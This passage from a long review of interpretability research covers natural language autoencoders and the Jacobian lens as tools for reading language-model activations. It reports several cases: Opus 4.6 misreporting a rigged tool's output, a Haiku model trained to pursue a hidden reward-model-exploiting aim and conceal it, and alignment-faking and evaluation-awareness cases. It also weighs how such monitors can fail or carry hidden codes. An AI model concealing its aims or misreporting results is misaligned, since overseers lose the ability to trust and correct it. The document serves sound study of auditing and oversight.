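- Give more weight to a claim if it recurs in the descriptions of several tokens.
- Check claims about the input against the input itself, which is always available.

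Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* page says that the company's researchers try to corroborate a finding with an independent method before fully trusting it. To check the couplet finding, they edited the description to be about a mouse and steered the model with the resulting vector, which often changed the rhyme.

Some evidence supports the first two rules. The researchers ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract and judge the checkable claims. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and most false claims were at least related to the text. One description of a passage about Korean historical records, for example, named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of annals that the passage didn't mention. To test the second rule, the researchers decoded the last ten tokens of each text. Claims in the final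 description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier positions.

All of this evidence concerns claims about the input, as the researchers acknowledge. To use the same rules for claims about a model's plans or beliefs, we have to assume that the NLA makes similar mistakes in both cases. This is a reasonable starting point, but it's hard to check.

A description that recurs at ten neighbouring tokens also provides less support than ten independent descriptions would, because the activations come from almost the same text and a single verbalizer describes them all. If the verbalizer tends to describe discretion as secrecy, it may do so at all ten tokens. Relying on recurrence can lead readers to dismiss a real thought as noise if the model represents it at only one token.

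The rules also can't be used to determine what a theme refers to. When a model summarises a spy novel, "secrecy" can pass all three rules without being evidence that the model itself is hiding anything.

### English prompts and Russian answers

The paper's best example of a useful description comes from pre-release tests of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the user wrote about being awake at 3 a.m. and drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

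Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the report that accompanied the model's release, describes signs of Russian before the word "vodka", which looks like the obvious trigger. At the word "next", in "next room", the decoded text included "the text opens with Russian", and an SAE feature for Russia also became active. At "sitting", the decoded text described the message as broken English, "likely translated from Russian". A language model's activation at one token can't contain information about later tokens, so "vodka" can't have caused these signs.

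The system card calls the decoding tool an activation oracle, but the tool wrote free text about each activation instead of answering questions, and was probably an early form of the NLA. The tool wrote that the text "opens with Russian", which is false, since the whole message is in English. A reader who followed the rule about themes would have kept "Russian" and looked for more, instead of dismissing the detail because it was literally false.

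When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the switch didn't depend on that word. They also decoded five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. In all five, descriptions named the language of the coming reply well before the model wrote any of it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA wasn't naming languages at random.

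The signs were so persistent and appeared so early that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data. Someone might have translated the prompts of foreign-language conversations into English and left the answers untranslated. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for traces of another language in English text and answer in that language. The researchers report that they later found training data matching this description.

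The faulty training pairs are stronger support than a second reading of the activations would be, because anyone can see that an English prompt has a Russian answer without trusting an NLA or an SAE. The hypothesis was also specific, as it predicted which half of each pair would be in the wrong language. Finding the pairs doesn't quite prove that they caused the switching. Researchers would need to train a comparable model without them and see whether the switching stopped. The model had also switched languages in all five transcripts, so they don't show how often descriptions name a foreign language when the model answers in English.

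It is less certain how much credit the descriptions deserve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question to a supervised tool would have led to the same observation, but in hindsight "What is the user's native language?" would have been a good one. An engineer who saw Russian answers to English prompts might also have immediately searched the data for mismatched languages. Still, the descriptions were evidence against the simpler explanation that the model was reacting to "vodka", and they mentioned translation before anyone had found translated data.

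In another case, the researchers already had a hypothesis before they used NLAs. Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out the correct answer to a mathematics problem, such as 24, but then kept giving a wrong one, such as 48, while appearing more and more frustrated. The researchers suspected that it had memorised problems with incorrect answers, and used NLAs to test this. They report that the descriptions also helped them trace this behaviour to training data.

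### The rigged calculation

An NLA can help distinguish between two explanations of the same output. During automated tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its instructions said that the user couldn't see the tool's output, but also told it to report results accurately.

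The model had either decided to deceive the user or solved the problem itself and relied on its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions supported the second explanation, suggesting that the model had calculated 491 before calling the tool and later used this stored answer when it wrote its reply.

The researchers compared this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature in a network contributed to a particular output. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model processed the original problem, before the tool had run. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the reply, but the "ends in 91" features had more influence. This agrees with the descriptions, and attribution graphs are prone to different errors because no language model writes them.

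The descriptions also referred to deception around the false report but not at the tokens before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The system card gives two of these descriptions. One, decoded just after "491", described the assistant as trying to give "a subtly wrong answer". The other included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Neither is literally accurate. The answer to the arithmetic problem was right, and only the report of the tool's output was false. "About to" also suggests a plan, although the model had already written the number.

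Two other findings from Anthropic together make it likely that the model represented its report as wrong in some way. SAE features for deception and mistakes became active after the answer. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?".

The evidence against a plan to deceive is weaker, because it depends partly on what the descriptions don't mention, and a description omits much of what an activation contains. In a different test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it might be in an evaluation, yet the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention this. So the lack of any mention of an intention to deceive before "491" can't rule one out. The attribution graph is better evidence, because it explains the answer without such an intention.

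The paper presents the case as an example of a workflow in which descriptions suggest an explanation and slower methods confirm it. The earlier system card describes a different order. SAE features related to bugs and deception raised the suspicion, the attribution graph suggested the harmless explanation, and the card then reports the decoded text as corroboration that the model associated its answer with deception. So the case is useful for showing that the methods agree, but it is poor evidence that descriptions produce hypotheses researchers wouldn't otherwise have had.

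### The auditing experiment

Case studies have a selection problem because researchers tend to publish the tips that worked. Researchers can also count the failures if they make many attempts at a problem with a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such an experiment on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit errors in reward models. Marks and colleagues had given the model this hidden aim for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

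The model's training had two stages. The first used invented documents about an invented Oxford study claiming that all reward models share 52 biases. Some of these biases are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advising anyone to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. An auditor who talks to the model will notice odd behaviour fairly soon, but has to work out what the oddities have in common.

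The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no information about the earlier study of this model. It could always talk to the model. Depending on the condition, it could also read NLA descriptions, look up active SAE features or search some of the training data. Each run ended when the agent submitted a report on the root cause and the behaviours that followed from it.

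A report succeeded if it established that the model knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon; listing the behaviours wasn't enough. The agent could name the Oxford study, find training documents about the biases, or point to internal evidence in which the model's own behaviour appeared as a case of reward-model bias. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until the grader's results matched their own. They also added a clause that gave credit for internal evidence, because an earlier version of the grader had undervalued it. They made no changes after that.

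This clause matters because a decoded sentence can now be enough for a win. That would be circular if nobody knew whether the sentence was true. Here the researchers know that the model learned about the biases, because another team trained it on the documents, but in a real audit they would not have that assurance.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* page gives the success rates for agents without training data. Those with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, and those without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The advantage depended on which data the agents could search:

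| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| All stages of training | Wins rose | No reliable gain |
| Only the first stage, including the invented documents | No gain, as search alone did well | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent asked the model for something like a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply and decoded the reply's activations. It then found descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

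The last row of the table limits the claim for NLAs. Agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents that could search everything. Those with all the data assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there, while those with only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. The researchers write that NLAs were almost a distraction in this condition. An ordinary search may be enough when the incriminating documents exist and an auditor can search them. NLAs are more promising when the documents are missing or very rare, or when they never existed because the model put an idea together from many harmless sources.

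The SAE did badly because it revealed individual habits, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Earlier auditing agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, and failed with one trained without them. In the new experiment, the researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that didn't contain the documents. This made the task harder for the SAE but also more realistic, because an auditor usually can't know which documents to include.

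When agents had no training data to search, at least 85% of runs failed even with an NLA. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already noticed with the idea of reward-model bias.

A low success rate per run matters less if auditors can do many runs. If every run had an independent 12% chance of success, ten runs would include at least one success about 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰), compared with about 26% if the chance were 3%. But an auditor with ten different reports would still have to decide which one to believe. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single earlier agent succeeded on the same hidden-aim model 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. That agent had different tools and a different underlying model, so its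 13% can't serve as a baseline for the NLA result.

The experiment also tests only one model, and researchers had implanted its aim. Anthropic cautions that implanted behaviours may not resemble those that develop by accident. A model that has learned from documents that list its biases by name may be unusually easy to describe in words.

### Did the verbalizer already know the secret?

The main objection to the experiment is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialised the NLA from the audited model, as they would in a real audit. The NLA's training text contained nothing about the Oxford study, but the verbalizer's weights already contained what the audited model had learned about it. So the verbalizer might have decoded only "chocolate in a recipe" from the activation and added "known reward-model bias" from its own weights.

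The researchers acknowledge that the initial weights contain this knowledge. They interpret the result as NLA training bringing out what the audited model knew, which could be true whether the knowledge came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. They also applied the NLA to nine prompts, including recipe requests and general questions such as "What is your hidden goal?" As training went on, the descriptions mentioned reward-model terms more often, and some named the invented Oxford study. Mentions also spiked around the middle of training, and the researchers don't know why. The study is very unlikely to have come from the NLA's general training text, but it could have come from either the activation or the verbalizer's weights.

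The system card describes a similar case. In research published in 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues told a model that Anthropic had a partner called Jones Foods and that the model should play down concerns about animal welfare. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a prompt in the same format that asked about animal welfare but didn't mention the company. The model's answer was harmless, but the decoded text included "Jones Foods" and references to December 2024, the month the research was published. This may well reflect an association in Opus 4.6. But the name could also have come from the decoding tool's own memory, because the tool had started as an early version of the same model, and an early version had sometimes invented instructions from Jones Foods on such prompts.

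For some purposes, it matters little whether the information in a description came from the activations or from the verbalizer. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has learned about reward-model biases can find out from a verbalizer with the same weights. A copy trained to describe activations may even reveal what the original learned to conceal. The source matters when the auditor wants to know what the model represented while it wrote the recipe. If the verbalizer added the bias itself, the description gives little evidence about why the model included chocolate.

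Comparing layers gives a partial answer. Only the NLA descriptions from the layer near the middle mentioned reward models, while those from a later layer mentioned particular biases. If a bias alone were enough to make the verbalizer produce a reference to the Oxford study, the later-layer descriptions should have mentioned it too. Earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues found a similar difference, with SAE-type features for reward-model bias near the middle but not at later layers. This agreement makes it more likely that the middle-layer activations contained the idea.

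But an activation from the middle might be a better cue for the verbalizer's own memory than one from a later layer. The NLAs for different layers were also trained separately, and the rise in mentions shows that their output can change for reasons nobody understands. The layer result also creates a practical problem, because the researchers knew from earlier work where to look, while an auditor of an unfamiliar model might choose the later layer and conclude that the biases had no common cause.

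Swapping the models would be a more direct test. A verbalizer that started from ordinary Haiku 3.5 could read the audited model's activations. If it named the Oxford study, the name would have to come from the activations, because ordinary Haiku never learned about the study. A verbalizer that started from the audited model could also read ordinary Haiku's activations, and if it named the study, the name would have to come from the verbalizer's weights.

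## The case that reconstruction does not show a description is true

NLA training rewards descriptions only for how well the original activations can be reconstructed from them. Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, but not that the text correctly describes what the activation does. The reconstruction score doesn't measure what they call faithfulness, which is whether the role a description gives to an internal state is the role that state plays in producing the output.

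### Picking out a state and explaining it

The main example is an invented description with two clauses. The first is that an internal state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first clause is enough for the reconstructor, we can delete the second without changing the score, or replace it with something false, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

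In a real NLA, the second clause would probably affect the reconstruction, and Šekrst and Geld allow for this. But the effect depends only on where the wording moves the rebuilt vector, so a false clause that moves it to the same place as a true one gets the same score.

The experiments with a length penalty showed that much of the text in real descriptions hardly affects reconstruction. Nobody knows whether that includes claims about a model's aims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that deleting a true claim raised the error more, on average, than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these claims were about the input text, and that false claims related to the input also mattered more than unrelated ones. They would expect this pattern if the score rewarded closeness to the activation, and true claims scored better only because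 they tend to be the closest.

They contrast this with testing by intervention, and their example of how to do it comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that a feature for Texas became active on the way to the answer, "Austin". The researchers tested this hypothesis by suppressing the Texas feature and putting one for California in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the original answer, the swap should have had no such effect.

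Haiku's answer in the test doesn't depend on what anyone has written about the feature. A reconstructor is much less independent, because it learned to read descriptions from the verbalizer it is supposed to check.

Two descriptions can also get the same reconstruction score without being equally useful. In the Dallas case, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, so they would score the same if the reconstructor recovered only Texas from each. But only the first phrase helps a reader see how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

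Intervention has weaknesses too. The features in the Dallas experiment belonged to a replacement model, which researchers had trained to imitate Haiku using parts that people can interpret. Šekrst and Geld consider this a real limit, but they do not think it invalidates the experiment, because the answer "Sacramento" came from Haiku itself. Attribution graphs also take a lot of human work for each prompt. An NLA is attractive because it avoids this work, but critics object that it also leaves out the test that intervention provides.

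### Three activations with the wrong labels

A small invented example shows that perfect reconstruction is compatible with descriptions that are all false. Take the three directions from the earlier toy model as three activations, one for elephants, one for secrecy and one for love. The verbalizer mixes up the labels, and the reconstructor learns to undo the mix-up:

| Activation | Verbalizer writes | Reconstructor returns | Squared error |
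|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants (0.6, 0.8) | "secrecy" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Secrecy (0.8, −0.6) | "love" | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Love (1, 0) | "elephants" | (1, 0) | 0 |

The error is zero and the FVE is 1, yet every label is wrong. There are six ways to assign three labels to three activations, and all six allow perfect reconstruction, although only one is correct. With ten of each, there would be 3,628,800 ways.

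The same holds for whole descriptions. Let p be any rule that exchanges texts one for one, and let p⁻¹ be the rule that reverses it. Start with a verbalizer V and a reconstructor R, and build a new pair in which the verbalizer writes p(V(h)) and the reconstructor applies p⁻¹ before reading. The new reconstruction is

R(p⁻¹(p(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),

which is the old one. Every activation gets the same reconstruction as before, so the loss is also the same, whatever the new texts mean in English.

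Intervention would expose the false labels. If we steered the model with the activation labelled "secrecy", it would start writing about elephants.

### What holds the labels in place

A real NLA is unlikely to swap its labels in this way. After the warm start, both halves use "elephants" to mean elephants, and the penalty on drift discourages the verbalizer from changing that. Both halves also began as copies of the target model, so the word "elephants" already puts the reconstructor into a state related to elephants. The two halves would have to change together to adopt a swapped code, because if the verbalizer alone began to write "secrecy" for elephants, reconstruction would get worse and its reward would fall.

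None of this guarantees that a description is true. Some of Claude's warm-start summaries will be wrong about the activation, and the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point even when that starting point is inaccurate. Even with a shared language, a wrong word with a similar meaning can be almost as useful for reconstruction as the right one.

Zhang and Turner, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested what happens when the starting point is false. They asked Claude to write warm-start statements that were related to each text but untrue. For an advertisement about arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. They then trained an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B on these statements, and another on normal summaries for comparison:

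| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's claims less plausible. Claude Opus 4.8 judged plausibility on 1,000 new passages, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text. The researchers call these claims "plausible" rather than "true" because they can't check what the model was computing.

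Training did remove some kinds of false text. In another run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence was gone from the output before step 100 of 780. When they instead had Claude write a love of Carthage into the descriptions, only 9% of outputs mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. False statements that vary with the activation can help it, so training creates much less pressure to remove them.

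The experiment is the nearest real counterpart to the swapped labels, but the resemblance may be partial. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and the part of a description about the final token matters most for reconstruction. An NLA trained on that part alone reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few true words may account for most of the reconstruction. Zhang and Turner's other explanation is that the false statements act somewhat like a code, varying with the text in some regular way that the reconstructor learns. They used one small model and a small training set, and even their normal NLA made far fewer plausible claims than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to Claude. The gap between reconstruction and truth is still hard to dismiss.

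### Looking for a hidden code

A code that depends on exact words should break when someone rewrites the text. If a reconstructor has learned that "secrecy" stands for elephants, replacing the word with "concealment" should make its reconstruction less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for steganography (hiding information in text that appears to be about something else) by rewriting descriptions in several ways and measuring how much FVE fell.

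Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims to make the description coherent, or compressing it into two or three sentences, lowered FVE more. Both of these rewrites remove information, so some loss was to be expected. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of a hidden code.

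This is good evidence against the crudest version of the swapped labels, in which particular words have private meanings. Rewriting tests would not detect a swap of concepts, in which "concealment" and its French equivalent both led the reconstructor to elephants, but such a swap seems unlikely given how training starts. Ordinary errors are a more serious problem, and rewriting tests can't detect them because a faithful French translation of a false English sentence is also false. Šekrst and Geld are worried about plain English that the reconstructor reads in the ordinary way but that is false, so their argument doesn't depend on a hidden code.

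### The right activation among a thousand

A related test measures whether a description is specific enough to identify the activation it came from. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, ran it on a system that turns middle-layer activations of Qwen3-8B into text and back. The system described 1,000 activations and rebuilt an activation from each description. In 95.7% of cases, the rebuilt activation was closer to its own original than to any of the others, and in 99.1% its original was among the nearest five.

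Chalnev cautions that the result, though it looks like strong support for the descriptions, "mostly confirms that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". In one example, the input was a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, and the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. The description got the person and the objects wrong, but it kept a female character who gives away countable things, which may well be enough to distinguish this activation from 999 others.

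Chalnev also found information that the descriptions left out. On arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe read the first digit of the answer from the activation every time. None of the 50 descriptions contained the exact answer. About half contained the right first digit, but the system tended to produce numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15 whatever the problem was, so some of those matches were probably luck. A probe at the last token scored 88.5% on judging whether a text was positive or negative, while a language model reading the descriptions scored 72.5%.

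Chalnev argues that this happens because training rewards any text that puts the second model into a similar state, and guessing the original input is often the easiest way to do that. Copying the prompt word for word would work very well but explain nothing. A supervisor who already knew which question to ask would do better with a probe.

### Identification and discrimination

The thousand-activation test compares descriptions of different activations, but someone using an NLA to oversee a model has to decide between competing descriptions of the same activation. Denamganaï, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, treats the two tasks as different games between a speaker and a listener.

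NLA training is a generative game, in which the listener has to rebuild the speaker's activation from a message. The game includes no alternatives, so the message never has to rule anything out. Oversight is a discriminative game, in which the listener must score the true accounts in a list of candidates above the false ones.

Denamganaï defines "true" using a relation R between activations and accounts, where (h, c) belongs to R if account c is true of activation h. One activation has many true accounts, including uninformative ones such as "the model is processing text", and one account can be true of many activations. Showing that an account came from an activation is therefore different from showing that it is true of that activation.

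The paper's central formal claim is a conjecture that Denamganaï doesn't prove. In its weakest form, the conjecture is that an NLA could minimise reconstruction error and identify every activation perfectly, yet do no better than chance, or as close to chance as we like, at ranking a true account above a false one. The swapped labels do at least this badly. For the elephant activation, the reconstructor would give the false label "secrecy" a perfect score and the true label "elephants" a lower one.

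A second form puts a limit on the listener's success rate:

success rate ≤ ½ + CLw / (σ√(2π))

w is the share of the wording that differs between the two accounts, L is the most that the reconstruction can turn per unit of changed wording, σ is the random variation in the scores, and C is a constant. If a rival account changes 2% of the words, the bound stays near one half unless the reconstructor is very sensitive to wording. The bound assumes that the reconstructor responds smoothly to edits and that the noise follows a particular distribution. The strongest form of the conjecture is that almost every optimal NLA would fail in this way. Denamganaï thinks this is probably false, because in some settings true descriptions could also be the ones that reconstruct well.

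The experiments used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 real chat conversations. The listener was the NLA's own reconstructor, and no human took part. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each candidate account and scored the account by how closely the rebuilt activation's direction matched that of the real one. The NLA's description served as the true account, and it scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons.

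Denamganaï then had another language model change one claim in each description. In one case, the only change was that the user asked about copyright compliance instead of trademark compliance. The original descriptions beat the altered ones only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, and the 95% interval, from 47% to 73%, includes chance.

The sizes of the changes explain why. The reconstructions already differed from the real activations by about 22 degrees. Making one claim false while keeping the rest of the wording increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor did respond weakly to meaning, since swapping single words without deliberately falsifying a claim gave results at chance, between 48% and 51%.

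The outside model's wording doesn't seem to be the cause. Its paraphrases typically moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description, while scrambling the word order moved it by 15.2%. Denamganaï had predicted more damage from paraphrasing. For about one paraphrase in twenty, the damage exceeded 25%, and nothing in their wording identified these paraphrases in advance.

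The 60.2% figure could make the NLA look worse than it is, because the experiment assumes that the NLA's own description is true. Zhang and Turner found that only 7.6% of claims from an NLA of the same model were plausible, though that NLA had less training data and the texts were different. If the released NLA also makes many false claims, some comparisons were between two false statements, and there was no reason for the listener to favour the original.

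All the edited claims were also about the conversation, so anyone who read it could have seen whether it concerned trademark or copyright. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about claims about a model's plans, as Denamganaï acknowledges. It does show that the reconstruction score is a poor way to check a single claim, at least for this NLA. One remedy would be to add a discriminative game to NLA training that rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that exclude false alternatives, but nobody has yet reported whether this works.

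### How much can corroboration repair?

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their objective does not require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. Šekrst and Geld credit them for checking their case studies by other means and don't accuse them of treating reconstruction as proof.

The dispute is about cases where other evidence is missing. Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice to corroborate explanations is soundest where people need it least. Researchers can check an explanation of a rhyme or a language switch, but a hidden aim in a real model, unlike the one in the auditing experiment, has no planted answer to check against. In the critics' view, even the NLA paper's checks on evaluation awareness confirm only that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use,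 not that the state is a belief about being tested.

This objection does not make such claims untestable. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose a test that needs no record of the model's aims. An auditor edits the clause in the description that explains what a state does, then reconstructs an activation from each version. If the reconstructions match, the score never supported the clause, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If they differ, the auditor steers the model with the difference and checks whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies.

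The couplet experiment already worked this way. Editing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme in about half of the samples. The critics accept this result but credit it to the steering rather than the reconstruction score, which would have been just as high for any other word that picked out the same region of activation space. They are right, but the NLA was still useful because the researchers used its description to decide what to edit.

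The proposed test works only for claims that predict a difference in behaviour. For example, "The model intends to conceal the macro" predicts that weakening the state will make the model more open about the macro. It's harder to tell by steering whether a state is a belief or merely a representation of the instructions, since both might change the output in the same way. Testing each claim also takes work, and an audit can produce thousands of descriptions.

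Šekrst and Geld therefore want the standard to depend on the stakes. For exploratory work, they would accept descriptions that come with a known error rate and that separate the words identifying a state from the words explaining it. In an audit, they would want an explanation to pass an intervention test before it enters the record. They would assume that uncheckable claims are wrong at least as often as checkable ones, which is cautious but which no one has shown to be true. The two kinds of words may be hard to separate, because a phrase such as "trying to mislead the grader" both helps identify the state and explains it.

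## Whether the words come from the activation, the prompt or the describing model

Intervention tests are slow, so it helps to first set aside decoded words that only repeat the prompt or reflect the describing model's general knowledge. The cleanest tests for such words have a known answer that only the activation could supply. In many published tests, the answer can be worked out from the prompt, or the describing model can supply it as well as the target model can.

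### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens avoids the second problem by design, since no describing model writes its words. They come from the target model's own weights. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the lens with calculus. Take an activation h at layer ℓ and position t, and the activation near the end of the network at the same position or a later one, t′. The Jacobian is a table of numbers giving the change in each entry of the later activation for a tiny change in each entry of h. The researchers compute it at many positions in a thousand prompts and take the average:

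J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result and apply W_U, the model's fixed table for turning a final activation into token scores:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The softmax turns scores into probabilities without changing their order. The tokens at the top of the list are the decoded words.

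Averaging over prompts helps the lens return the concept rather than one particular use of it. Suppose that a small step in the French direction raises the score of "Hugo" by 2 in a prompt that asks for a French author and by 0 in nine other prompts, while it raises the score of "French" by 0.5 in all ten. "Hugo" would rank first in the first prompt alone. Averaged over the ten, "Hugo" gets 0.2 and "French" gets 0.5, so "French" ranks first.

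The method can only produce single tokens, so "blackmail" comes out as "black". In roughly the first third of the layers, its lists are mostly noise.

Even a tool without a describing model can produce words that don't come from the activation. The tuned lens, an older method, fits a map at each layer so that the output matches the model's final prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in the early layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over applying W_U directly comes from a constant that the map adds to every activation. A word that comes from this constant would appear whatever the activation was.

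The researchers compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that is neither in the prompt nor the model's predicted next token. The Jacobian lens recovered the most concepts on all six sets, and the tuned lens recovered almost none on two of them. The recovered concepts can't have been copied from the prompt, but a person could still infer them by reading it, which is how the researchers knew the right answers.

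### Thinking of one thing while writing another

In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They applied the lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". The lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers and also listed words such as "thinking" and "imagery". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the next piece of the word. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 instead of concentrating on citrus fruits, "nine" appeared at the same fragment, followed by "seven" at later layers.

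The prompt mentioned citrus fruits but not oranges, and gave the sum but not the answer, so the lens wasn't just repeating the prompt. But anyone who read the prompt could have guessed both words. The lens adds only that the model represents these things while copying a sentence about a painting, and that "nine" comes before "seven".

The researchers repeated the task with many targets and wordings. Without instruction, the target almost never reached the top of the list. Telling the model to think about the target raised the rate substantially. When the researchers told it that the target was irrelevant, the rate was lower but still above zero. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents this as the model controlling its internal representations on request, though imperfectly.

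An appendix to the full paper suggests that control explains less of the result. In two of the three kinds of task, merely mentioning the target put it at the top of the list on most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the target gave about the same rate as merely mentioning it. So a reading of "orange" during the copying may mostly reflect the mention of citrus fruits in the prompt. The model does have some control, because calling the target irrelevant lowered the rate well below that of a mere mention.

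Two other experiments show that the lens doesn't simply describe the text. In one, the researchers gave the model the same passage with two different questions. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens's lists. The word did appear, at three positions in the passage, when they asked what part of speech would come next. A reader of the passage could have supplied the label in both cases, so the passage alone doesn't explain when it appeared.

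In the other case, the model processed JavaScript code after being told to imagine that the code was Python. Across this and three similar tasks, the instruction typically raised the imagined property in the lens's lists by several standard deviations. It barely changed the reading of a separate probe for the property, from which the part visible to the lens had been removed, while real examples of the property changed that reading by three to six standard deviations. A decoded "python" can therefore come from an instruction while most of the activation still represents JavaScript.

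Laserson's *Can Claude Feel An Injected Thought?* describes a more striking case. A prompt asks the model to think about African elephants while it answers a history question, and "a whole herd of elephants" turns up in its internal state but not in its answer. The paper's main examples of this task use citrus fruits, arithmetic and the number of characters in a line. Its "elephant" reading comes from the prompt about planted thoughts, which didn't ask the model to think about any animal. The African elephants would fit the paper's general finding, but they are better treated as an illustration than a measured result.

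### Concepts planted in the activations

Researchers can also use concept injection, which lets them know the correct answer in advance. They add a concept's direction to the activations while the model processes unrelated text, then check whether a tool or the model itself can name the concept. Because the text doesn't contain the concept, a correct answer probably came from the activations.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey used this method to test whether Claude could detect a thought planted in its own activations. According to Laserson, the model detected about 20% of the injections and reported no tampering when there was none. The second result matters as much as the first, because a model that always reported tampering would catch every injection. The later experiment with the Jacobian lens couldn't measure false alarms, because the prewritten start of the answer forced the model to name something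 even when the researchers had planted nothing.

Laserson also writes that the researchers "overwrote" the model's "elephant" with "lightning", but they added the lightning direction without removing the elephant one. The experiment therefore shows that a planted concept can dominate whatever was already there.

Bazzani and Mossing adapted 58 of Lindsey's concepts to test NLAs. For each concept, they derived a direction from pairs of passages written by Claude Opus 4.8. They added this direction to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12 while the model processed 48 unrelated educational documents, and had the NLA describe the resulting activations. Another language model judged whether each description was noticeably about the concept. The NLA named concepts more reliably from activations at layers 12 and 18 than from activations at layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

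This is good evidence that an NLA can read something from an activation that isn't in the text. The test may be a poor guide to how often NLAs pick up fainter concepts, because its main version added a vector as long as a typical activation at that layer, which makes the concept unusually prominent.

Secret words provide a less artificial test. Bazzani and Mossing took 20 copies of Qwen3-8B that hint at a secret word and gave each copy 100 prompts. The NLA described the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn, before the copy had written any hints. Claude then read the description and guessed three words. This counted as a success if one of them was the secret word, even if the description didn't contain it.

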